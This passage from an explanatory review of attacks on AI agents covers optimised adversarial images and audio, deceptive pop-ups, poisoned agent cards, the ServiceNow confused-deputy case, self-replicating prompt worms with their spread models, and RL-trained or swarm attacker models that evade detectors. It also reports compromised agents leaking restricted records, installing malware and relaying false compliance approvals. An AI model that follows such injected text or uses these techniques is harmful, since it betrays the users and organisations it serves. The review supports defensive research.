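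Their proposed detector separates the recording into individual voices, checks whether the first two belong to the same speaker, and transcribes the second to see whether it contains a command. It reduced the average success of ultrasound attacks from 81.6% to 34.0%. It raised no false alarms in 200 tests with noise from a public station, but raised 70 in 200 with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. An attacker who can imitate the user's voice well could also defeat the speaker comparison.

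### Changes computed from a model's gradients

An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can do without words. The attacker chooses the output they want and searches for a small change to the image that makes the model likely to produce it. Let x be the original image, δ the change to its pixels, c everything else in the input (such as the user's request), and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the desired output. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

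L(δ) = −[log P(y₁ | x + δ, c) + log P(y₂ | x + δ, c, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x + δ, c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the changed image and the tokens before it. L gets smaller as the whole output becomes more likely, and the limit ε keeps the change hard to see. The gradient of L shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to reduce L. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats this thousands of times. The same method works on a recording, where δ changes the sound wave.

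The attacker usually has to guess c, because they don't know what the user will ask. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore minimised the average of L over 100 sample requests, then tested the recording with 100 others. They also added a term that rewards attention to the altered sound. On one model, recordings optimised for a single request caused the intended misbehaviour only 18% to 65% of the time with new requests. Optimising for many requests raised this above 77%.

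Codebooks create a further difficulty because a tiny change in the sound usually doesn't change which entry is chosen as the nearest, so the gradient disappears. The researchers replaced this choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This worked on most models with codebooks, but much less well on SpeechGPT, whose codebook has only 1,000 entries and so gives the attacker fewer sounds to use.

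Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied this kind of optimisation to prompt injection in 2023. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, they showed on two models that altered sounds could make the model output an instruction that influenced the rest of the conversation, though a listener could hear the alterations. *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, showed that optimised images could make a model whose weights the attacker had produce a chosen string or leak its context. An attacker without a model's weights could try an image optimised on another model, but Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that such images transferred poorly.

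Since then, attacks on models with public weights have become much more practical. Dai and colleagues changed only a square of about 300 by 300 pixels on a web page, a space an advertiser might rent, and used an image generator to make it look natural. On each of four open models, the agent proposed the attacker's chosen next action in at least 95% of 163 web tasks. Preparing one image took about an hour on average.

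Chen, Wang and colleagues disguised their changes to recordings as room echo. Across 13 open models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the type of misbehaviour, which included making a voice agent download a file or e-mail the user's calendar to someone else. Altering only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording succeeded 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds succeeded 89% of the time. A participant in a long online meeting could therefore attack the assistant that summarises it, provided the attacker has the weights of the model the assistant runs on.

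Images optimised to attack some models still mostly fail on unrelated ones. Chen, Tsai and colleagues optimised images on three small open models at once, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, but none worked on any of the six models in their study. An earlier method by other researchers also never succeeded, and a third method's best success rate was 10%, for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

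This is partly because the attack needs an exact output. Suppose a tool call has 20 tokens and the image makes each one 99% likely on the model used to prepare the image. That model then produces the complete call 82% of the time. If each token is only 80% likely on another model, the complete call appears about 1% of the time. An image that only has to change a classifier's label for a photograph can lose much more of its effect and still work.

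Related models are a different matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues took recordings that had worked on open models from Microsoft and Mistral and sent them to the same companies' commercial voice agents. Against the two agents closest to the open models, success rates ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the misbehaviour. Against a larger Mistral model that shared only the part that processes sound, they ranged from 14% to 65%. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives some protection against this kind of attack, but less if its developer has published a close relative. A company that downloads its model from a public hub, like the one in the invoice example, doesn't have that protection at all. (An optimised image can also spread from agent to agent, as in the Agent Smith experiment of 2024.)

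Detectors can spot optimised recordings because they draw so much of the model's attention. One detector that measured this caught 93% of them with few false alarms. When the attacker made recordings that drew less attention, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Asking the model to review its own answer for signs of an attack caught only 28%.

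### Ordinary-looking screens

A web page can mislead an agent without hiding any text or altering any pixels. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, around pop-ups like those people click every day. They placed them over screenshots of ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, and gave the agent an ordinary task on each site, such as summarising the day's news.

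The six pop-ups were two human-verification checks, two sign-in prompts, an offer of notifications and an offer of a browser extension. The button on each led to one of three attacker-controlled payloads: a file download, a sign-in form or a permission request page. The researchers combined ten sites, six pop-ups and three payloads into 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 in total. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot and clicks at a position on it.

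Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with public weights. With no defence, the pages compromised the browser-use agent in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. A run counted as a compromise if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in form or submitted its consent on the permission page. This definition is slightly broad, since typing into a form doesn't prove the agent gave away a real password.

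Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then added defences, with 11 configurations for the browser-use agent and ten for the computer-use agent. For each page and defence, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and the page's background in up to ten rounds, counting the original page as the first. The model had a description of the defence and received feedback after each attempt, but it could not change the user's task or the button's destination. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in compromise before and after these revisions, for four of the defences and as an average across all of them.

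| Defence | Browser-use, before | Browser-use, after | Computer-use, before | Computer-use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD (examples in the prompt) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| Average of all defences | 81.4 | 91.99 | 78.2 | 91.87 |

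The average compromise rates after revision are about the same as those for the original pages with no defence. But most of the defences had already failed before the attacker adapted to them, so adaptation mattered mainly against the few that had worked. Three of the detectors never raised an alarm on the original pages, and prompts telling the agent to ignore pop-ups or injected instructions did not reduce the compromise rate.

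SnapGuard was the most impressive of these at first, and its result shows why a low static rate needs an explanation. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity. Plain borders in the browser-use screenshots pushed most of them below the detector's threshold, so it was largely reacting to how the test pages looked. Once the attacker could revise the pages, that protection mostly disappeared.

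A screenshot shows a button but not its destination, which is in the page's HTML, the code behind the page. Two pages can therefore look identical down to the last pixel even though the "Continue" button opens the site's real sign-in form on one and downloads malware on the other. A detector that receives only the screenshot, however large or well trained, gets the same input both times and must give the same verdict, so it will either miss the attack or block the safe page.

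Detectors can work well when the image itself reveals the attack. On VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task, WARD-2B reduced the compromise rate to zero for both kinds of agent, but it made little difference on the new pages. After Zhang, Zhong and colleagues trained it further on their own attack pages, it stopped every attack, but it had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. Its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both agents to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent.

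A detector needs a page's HTML to judge a link, but the HTML may not be enough. WARD is designed to use both the HTML and a screenshot, and it still missed the original pages. A detector also has to determine whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the site, which is difficult because many legitimate websites send visitors elsewhere to sign in.

### How much of this is visual?

Most of the AdaptiveVPI result looks like ordinary deception. The benchmark excludes pixel-level tricks, and its pop-ups contain plain English that a hurried person might well click on too. The browser-use agent could read the full message only in the screenshot, so the attack was visual, but the deception probably worked because the request was plausible in that setting.

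The transfer results support this reading. Pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised agents on two unrelated models, Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in 84% to 95% of runs on average. Gradient-optimised images scored close to zero when researchers moved them between unrelated models. Evidently, every model that can read a false security check interprets it in much the same way, whereas the effect of altered pixels may depend on details of a single model.

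The most resistant defences also examined the action more than the image. DeAction checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task, and after adaptation the permission pages succeeded against it only 43.3% of the time on the browser-use agent. However, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on honest pages. Showing the same pop-ups to agents as text and to people as web pages would better test how much the image matters, but AdaptiveVPI includes neither comparison.

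Repeat-After-Me would not deceive a person in this way, because its line of text is plainly addressed to a machine. It works because models tend to continue a reply once they have started it. Its test was also harder than AdaptiveVPI's. Repeat-After-Me targeted leading commercial models and needed an exact tool call that had nothing to do with the user's question, while AdaptiveVPI targeted small open models and needed only a click that seemed to be part of the task. The attacker also had up to 1,600 tries in one study and ten in the other. The pop-ups' higher success rate, 92% against 47%, therefore doesn't show that they are the stronger attack. It is also weak evidence about the best browser agents, some of which had very low attack success rates on other tests by mid-2026.

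The AdaptiveVPI pop-ups are more like the invoice with a false account number, since both work by making the agent believe something untrue. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *Hallucination as Exploit* that prompt-injection filters look for commands, so they can miss such attacks. A model can also form a false belief by misreading the screen, with no attacker involved.

Their solution is to check the model's account of the screen independently instead of treating it as evidence. Before a click, for example, separate programs check that the button exists at that position, fits the task and comes from a trusted source. They compare the text on the screen with the page's code and with the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. If a required fact lacks support, a fixed rule blocks the action or asks the user, regardless of the model's output.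 In 200 complete tasks and 120 browser tasks, the system carried out no unsafe actions. Without the comparison between sources, 40% of the attacks that relied on the model being wrong about the screen got through.

Such a system can catch the AdaptiveVPI pop-ups only if it checks where the button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show. It also needs at least one source that the attacker has not corrupted. Zhang, Zheng and Yang warn that their guarantee fails if the attacker controls the page's code, appearance and accessibility tree as well as the browser's record of where the page came from. Other designs go further and keep untrusted material away from the component that plans the agent's actions.

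## How does an attack pass from one AI agent to another?

Companies often divide a long job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. An orchestrator splits the job into tasks, gives each task to a specialist agent and combines the results. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built such a system to analyse financial documents. Its orchestrator directs five specialists, which retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse the figures, check the work against regulations and write the final output.

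The retrieval agent reads outside material and sends summaries to the orchestrator, which sends instructions to all the other agents. An attacker who can influence one summary may therefore reach an agent that never reads an outside document.

### How agents exchange work

In the simplest arrangement, agents pass text along a chain. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) compared chains in which every agent saw the whole conversation with chains in which each saw only part of what earlier agents had written. Agents can also share a memory, usually a database that they search for relevant text before each task. If one agent saves a poisoned e-mail there, another may retrieve it weeks later, even though the two never exchanged a message.

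Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents from different companies the common format they need. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* describes a client agent that acts for the user and requests work from a remote agent at a web address. Each remote agent has an agent card that describes its skills and address, and the client agent uses these cards to decide where to send a task.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the agent card. If the software pastes the card into the client model's input, the remote agent's publisher can give that model instructions by writing them in the agent's description. The attack can succeed before the remote agent has done any work. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on the same weakness, notes that companies often add other people's agents to their systems as open-source code.

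A malicious remote agent can also do its job properly at first, then slip extra instructions into the conversation. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) describes this technique, called agent session smuggling. According to Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that identified it, the technique depends on the agents remembering earlier turns.

A specialist can't ignore instructions in the orchestrator's messages, because its job is to do what the orchestrator requests. The orchestrator also has to act on what specialists tell it, for example when one reports that a filing lacks an annex and someone should fetch it. Real requests and injected ones arrive as ordinary text in the same channel.

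Labelling the sender helps very little by itself. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model could tell the message from a user's request. This reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Labels also made little difference in the role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues.

### From a filing to the orchestrator

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a company filing that Paul and Nandy's system will read. The instruction is for the agent that reads the filing to end its summary with a note that the compliance check is complete and the company has passed.

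The retrieval agent opens the filing, and the hidden line enters its input along with its system prompt. If the agent complies, it writes the note into its summary in its own words. A filter on incoming documents would not check this note, because the agent wrote it inside the system. The orchestrator receives the summary in the usual format, skips the compliance agent and sends the work on to be written up.

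In this version, the orchestrator acts on a false report rather than an instruction from the attacker, as the payments agent did when it paid the wrong account. The attacker could instead have the summary include a request, such as one to run a piece of code, which the orchestrator would then pass to the code agent. A defence that removes instructions from messages might stop the request but would leave the false report in place.

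Paul and Nandy measured both steps separately. Poisoned documents made the retrieval agent act outside its role in 48% of attempts, and poisoned responses from one agent to another succeeded in 36%. They describe the second attack as coming from an already compromised agent. If that is right and the two steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time (0.48 × 0.36). Each further agent that has to comply lowers this figure, unless the attack becomes more convincing along the way.

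### The confused deputy

A confused deputy uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a clear example in Now Assist, a set of AI agents sold by the business-software company ServiceNow. The Hacker News (2025) reported his finding in November.

Now Assist agents can recruit each other for tasks they can't complete alone. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel belong to the same team and can discover one another, often without the customer's administrators realising it.

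Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user account that could open tickets but not read other people's. From that account, he opened a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one. He added that the agent could look for another agent to do this if it was unable to.

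When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the platform found the second agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the ordinary user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout.

The agents had the necessary access because they ran with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. Any permission check would have passed, since administrators may read restricted tickets and the system had no record that the request came from someone who wasn't allowed to read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to e-mail records out of the company and to give a malicious user the administrator's role.

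ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. He recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends e-mail, and putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless one cannot recruit a powerful one. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, but neither measure requires it.

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list confused deputies and the abuse of delegation between agents as separate kinds of failure, but add that a real incident may involve several kinds at once. This attack did, since it needed both a powerful agent and a weak one that could call on it.

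### Do models obey other agents more readily?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports three ways of trying to make agents install malware on a test machine. Typing the request directly worked on 17 of the 18 models tested. Hiding it in a document as tiny white text worked on 15. All 18 installed the malware when the request was hidden in a document read by one agent, which then asked a second agent to run the command.

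The 100% figure is the share of models on which at least one attempt succeeded, after the researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each. When the request came through another agent, the most effective version worked on all 18 models, but another version worked on only half of them. When the researchers hid the request in a document for a single agent, the most effective version worked on 14.

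All three models that had resisted the document attack, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran the command when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to each other than to people. This is the best evidence so far that agents trust other agents more, but the two tests differed in more than the sender. The document surrounded the command with demands in capital letters to run it immediately, while the second agent received only the command. Its system prompt also said that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, and running commands was its only job. The same models might have obeyed a person who sent the same command to an agent set up this way.

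A follow-up with three of the models gave the opposite result for one tool. The researchers replaced the agents' full command-line access with a tool meant only to ping a network address (check whether it responds). Typed requests and poisoned documents still got malware onto the machine, because the models passed the tool an address with an extra command attached. The attack failed in the two-agent system because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. It worked again when the researchers switched to a file-search tool with a built-in option to run other programs.

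Paul and Nandy's results also give little reason to think that messages from other agents are especially persuasive. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks through tool outputs such as retrieved documents. The attacks differed between the two channels, so this comparison is not controlled either.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An attack can spread much further if each agent it reaches passes it on in full. Greshake and colleagues described prompts as worms in 2023, after their experiment with a mock e-mail assistant. Three studies from 2024 tested how such prompts might spread.

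Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, called their version Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. They built an e-mail assistant that saved incoming messages to a database and retrieved relevant ones when it drafted a reply. The attacker's e-mail contained a jailbreak (j), an instruction to repeat the prompt (r) and a malicious task (m). If the attack works, the model G turns an input containing these parts into an output that contains them too:

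G(text₁ + j + r + m) → text₂ + j + r + m + p

Here text₁ and text₂ are ordinary writing, and p is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of private details from the owner's other e-mails. The recipient's assistant saves this reply to its own database, and the cycle can begin again. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack works only if the assistant automatically saves, retrieves and processes the message.

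Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 2,000 real e-mails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. It compromised a new assistant about once in every five e-mails the model generated. They ran the test in a laboratory, on an application they had written.

Lee and Tiwari studied agents working together on one task. In their data-theft attack, the first agent reads a web page containing a malicious prompt and copies the prompt into its message. The second agent, which manages a database, adds customer records to a section of the prompt that serves as a shared notebook. The third writes code that sends the notebook to the attacker. Each agent carries out the part of the prompt meant for its role, so the attacker can use a combination of tools that no single agent has.

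They compared the self-copying prompt with a simpler attack that told the first agent to say "perform A", so that the second would receive "perform A" as an instruction. When agents saw only part of the conversation, the simpler attack rarely got past the second agent, and only the self-copying prompt could compromise more agents. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often in this setting than when all the agents saw everything, because it stopped spreading if one agent failed to copy it. When there were more than three agents and all of them saw the full conversation, the simpler attack was slightly better at stealing data, probably because each agent had less to do.

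GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models tested, was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack. But it was more dangerous once compromised, because it copied the prompt more accurately and made fewer mistakes with the malicious task.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, spread an attack through an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents, each with an album of recent images, chatting in random pairs. In each pair, one agent chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers optimised one image so that agents would choose it whatever the topic, and so that both agents in the pair would produce a harmful sentence. Almost all the agents had produced such a sentence within 32 rounds.

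The million-agent run started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Starting from a single agent would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions. In a smaller simulation, plain written instructions did not infect any agents, whether in text or in a picture.

The attack also benefited from the agents all running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model whose weights the researchers had used to prepare the image. When the agents were split between two models, the image still reached almost all of them, but the researchers had optimised it on both models. Optimised images rarely work on unrelated models, so a population running many different models would probably be much harder to infect this way.

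### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Whether an attack spreads depends on how many new agents each compromised agent infects on average:

R = number of contacts × chance of passing the attack on

Suppose each compromised agent contacts five clean ones and has a 30% chance of infecting each. It then causes 1.5 new infections on average (R = 1.5), those cause 2.25, and the tenth step adds about 58. If a defence halves the chance of infection to 15%, R falls to 0.75, and one infected agent leads to only about three more in total before the attack dies out. A defence that still lets 15% of attacks through can therefore stop an epidemic, although it can't protect the first victim.

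For Morris II, the formula shows that the rate of one in five is not enough to predict an outbreak. An infected assistant that writes ten e-mails to people with similar assistants would infect about two of those assistants. If it writes only four before it stops retrieving the poisoned message, R is 0.8.

Gu and colleagues wrote a more detailed version for their chatting agents. Let c be the share of agents that have the image, β the chance that an agent with the image passes it on when asking a question, and γ the chance that an infected agent loses it in a given round. Then the share changes over time t as

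dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. A given pair consists of an infected agent asking and a clean agent answering with probability c(1 − c), and there is one pair for every two agents, which explains the division by two. The second term counts recoveries. When c is close to zero, 1 − c is close to one, so the infection grows only if β/2 is greater than γ, or

β > 2γ

If so, the share of infected agents approaches 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. Otherwise it falls to zero.

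This threshold is the same as R > 1. An infected agent asks questions in half the rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects R = β/(2γ) others while most of the population is clean. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the infection settles at 75% of agents. Raising γ to 0.5 lowers R to 0.8, and the infection disappears.

In the simulation, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the malicious one out of its album, so agents with smaller albums recovered faster. In one set of runs, reducing the album from ten images to two slowed the infection but did not stop it, lowering the share of agents showing symptoms in the 16th round from 78% to 54%.

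Memory also determined whether an attack spread in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, where agents talked in pairs and a model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. The self-copying prompt scored about 2, so agents soon stopped retrieving it, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the rating model to score it 10, the prompt infected every agent in a town of 20 in about six turns.

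In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on the unmodified code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. A message persuades the agent to write the attack into a settings file that it loads at every start. The new settings make the agent run the attacker's task whenever it restarts and send the attack to other agents in its shared channels. The researchers connected several agents through a simulated chat channel and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved it, ran the attacker's task and passed the attack on.

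The attack passed from one agent to another in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. The success rate was 82% when an infected agent recommended a malicious add-on skill, 55% when it wrote the attack out in a message, and 51% when it shared a link to the attack.

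Written copies of the attack also weakened as each model rewrote the text for the next. A "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion", and chains lasted an average of three steps out of a possible five. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 steps, because every agent received the same file. Some infected agents refused to run the malicious task but still passed on the attack, so blocking dangerous commands would not have stopped the spread.

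If each infected agent meets five others, R is 4.2 for Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi, and the worm would die out only if its success rate fell below 20%. The five contacts are an assumption, and the projection also assumes that every agent meets the same number of others and runs on the same model. The researchers did not release the worm among the more than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw in active use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another worm, which spreads between different agent frameworks through the files they keep.

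### What stops an attack between agents?

Cohen and colleagues built a filter that detects worms by checking whether a model's output repeats its input. The filter caught every worm in their tests and raised false alarms 1.5% of the time. It would probably miss a false report that an agent writes in its own words, such as the compliance note, and it might miss a worm that passes on only a link.

Lee and Tiwari found that simple defences worked poorly alone but well in combination. Marking text with a special symbol blocked every attack at first, but 76% got through after they rewrote the attack. Marking the text and naming the agent that sent it blocked every attack, while repeating the user's request and naming the sender let 16% through. They wrote these attacks by hand, and they expect automatically generated ones to succeed more often.

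OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped AgentWorm completely. Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined public configurations and found none that enabled the controls needed to break the infection cycle.

Paul and Nandy tested the widest range of defences. They tried 14 attack routes on their six-agent system, with 50 attack texts for each route, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They then added four defences:

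- signatures on messages between agents, with a record of where each message came from
- checks on everything entering or leaving an agent, including a classifier that looks for instructions
- access only to the tools that each agent's role requires
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns in the agents' communication

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for each type of attack.

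| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| With signatures and records | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| With checks on each agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| With limited tool access | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| With monitoring | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| With all four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

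According to Paul and Nandy, the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% matches the average across the 14 routes, but weighting the last row by the number of routes in each group gives about 3.2%, not 4.2%, and they do not explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement, and the defences added only about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

The starting figure of 31.2% may be too high for any one system. Paul and Nandy tested three models and reported the highest rate for each route, so the figure can combine the weaknesses of different models. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, were also old by 2026. However, an adaptive attacker would probably do better than 4.2%, because the researchers refined their attack texts to get past the system prompt but kept them fixed when testing the four defences.

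The checks look for instructions in every message an agent receives. They greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs, but the success rate of attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. Signatures, which don't depend on what a message says, reduced that rate to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature.

That explanation works only for forged messages. In the attack through the poisoned filing, the retrieval agent writes the false compliance note itself and signs it with its own key, so the signature is valid. The paper does not describe how the poisoned messages entered the system. If the tests mostly used unsigned messages, the 2.8% would measure how well the system detects forgeries and would have little bearing on compromised agents.

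The record attached to each message could help more, because it lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it was doing and the agents that contributed earlier. The orchestrator could use it to reject a compliance approval that did not come from the compliance agent, which would stop the false note. This requires a rule about which agents may make which claims, but Paul and Nandy describe only checking signatures and quarantining unsigned messages. The rule would still fail if the poisoned text reached the compliance agent, because the approval would then come from the right agent. A record that also listed the outside documents behind each message would allow a stricter rule, such as requiring a person to confirm any approval based on them.

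In Costello's ServiceNow attack, every agent was genuine, so signatures on their messages would all have been valid. To stop the attack, the platform would have needed a record that the request came from a ticket written by an ordinary user, and would have had to apply that user's permissions instead of the administrator's.

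## What changes when the attacker is itself a model?

In most of the experiments on communicating agents, people wrote the attack and the models passed it on. A model can also write the attack itself, as in the tests of document images and pop-ups, where a second model kept rewording the text. The attacking model starts with a description of the agent's task and the action the attacker wants, and proposes text to hide in a web page or tool result. A program runs the agent on that text and returns the outcome, sometimes with a score or a record of what the agent did. The attacking model then revises its text, and the loop repeats until an attack works or the attempts run out.

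The simplest way to make a model attack other models is to prompt a capable one, which then searches from scratch for an attack on each target. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model's weights according to its successes and failures. Training takes far more computation at first, but afterwards the model may need only a few drafts of an attack for each target. The main drawback, according to *Agent Against Agent* (2026), is that trained attackers often work poorly on models they did not train against.

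### Learning from success and failure

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker called RL-Hammer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, it wrote eight injections. An injection earned a reward of 1 if the target model called the right tool with the right details, and 0 otherwise. Training then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

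advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one injection in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the attacker more likely to write text like the success. If all eight fail, as they nearly always do against a well-defended model, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. To avoid this, the researchers trained the attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, with partial credit for beating only one.

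Before training, Llama never succeeded against GPT-4o or GPT-5. Attackers trained against those models succeeded in 98% of test cases on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5. The test was easy for the attacker because the agent had only two tools, the one the user's task required and the one the attacker was trying to make it call. On a more realistic benchmark with many tools, the success rate against GPT-4o was 51%.

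RL-Hammer tended to reuse one template for every goal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded variety, it changed the capitalisation or added an irrelevant question at the start. The attacker trained against GPT-4o also succeeded only 1% of the time against GPT-5. RL-Hammer did learn to avoid detection, however. A language model acting as a detector caught 85% of the attacks on one small model, but none once the researchers added its verdict to the reward, and 97% of the attacks still worked. An attacker that can query a detector can therefore use it to train attacks that evade it.

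By September 2026, RL-Hammer no longer worked on newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that it never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra. They instead trained a model with only four billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra, each harder to attack than the last. With ten tries per test case, the trained attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

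Training on the intermediate target, Luna, was essential. An attacker trained only on GPT-5 nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts, so further training started with no successes to learn from and ended at 1.6%. After training on Luna as well, the attacker beat Terra at least once on 11 of 180 training tasks, which was enough for it to improve.

The attacks became calmer in tone as the targets became harder to exploit. An attacker trained against a weak model wrote in capital letters that the agent must abandon the user's request. The one trained against Terra rewrote the request as a numbered list, with the attacker's action as step one. An earlier attack on Prompt Sandwiching used much the same trick, but this attacker's instructions did not suggest it, so the model learned it from reward alone.

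This attacker also transferred better than RL-Hammer. With no further training, it succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, its success rate was only 7.3%. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, and doing so might raise that figure. On the subset of tasks used for training, the attacker's initial success rate was 16.7% on Sol, compared with 6.1% on Terra when training there began.

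### A swarm of attackers

In a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues prompted the attacker model rather than training it. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for an ordinary task and the attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool with specified details. In one, a user books a chemistry tutor, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The action is harmless, so the agent has to ignore the instruction because it came from a tool result, and can't rely on recognising danger.

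Eight teams of two agents searched for an attack in each scenario. Each agent could test up to 20 drafts, for a maximum of 320 across all teams. Agents received partial credit for a near miss, such as calling the right tool with one wrong number. They shared notes and a list of the best drafts, and each team started with a strategy that had worked on an older Gemini model. In the main tests, the agents could not see the target's written reasoning.

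The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. The first three columns of results count only the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
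| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This is good evidence that the attacker's capability matters, because the attacking model changed while the scenarios, targets and number of tries stayed the same. Argon looked perfectly safe at 150 tries until another copy of Argon attacked it. Testing a model only with weaker attackers can therefore be misleading, even if those attackers adapt.

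Kurakin and colleagues read the records and found that Argon's agents checked the shared list more often than the other attackers' agents did and gathered around promising drafts sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task depended on. The researchers suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at injection, and Argon scored far higher than the other attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws. However, the study compared only five attackers, and the pattern depends heavily on Argon. GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on the same test but was no better at injection.

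The main results may understate what such a swarm can do, because the researchers kept its collection of strategies fixed. In a separate test, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash starting with no strategies. Gemini resisted in 35% of scenarios when the collection stayed empty, but in only 5% when the swarm could save each success and reuse it in later scenarios. Access to the target's reasoning also helped. As the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash never beat Argon within 150 tries in the main test, but it won in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning.

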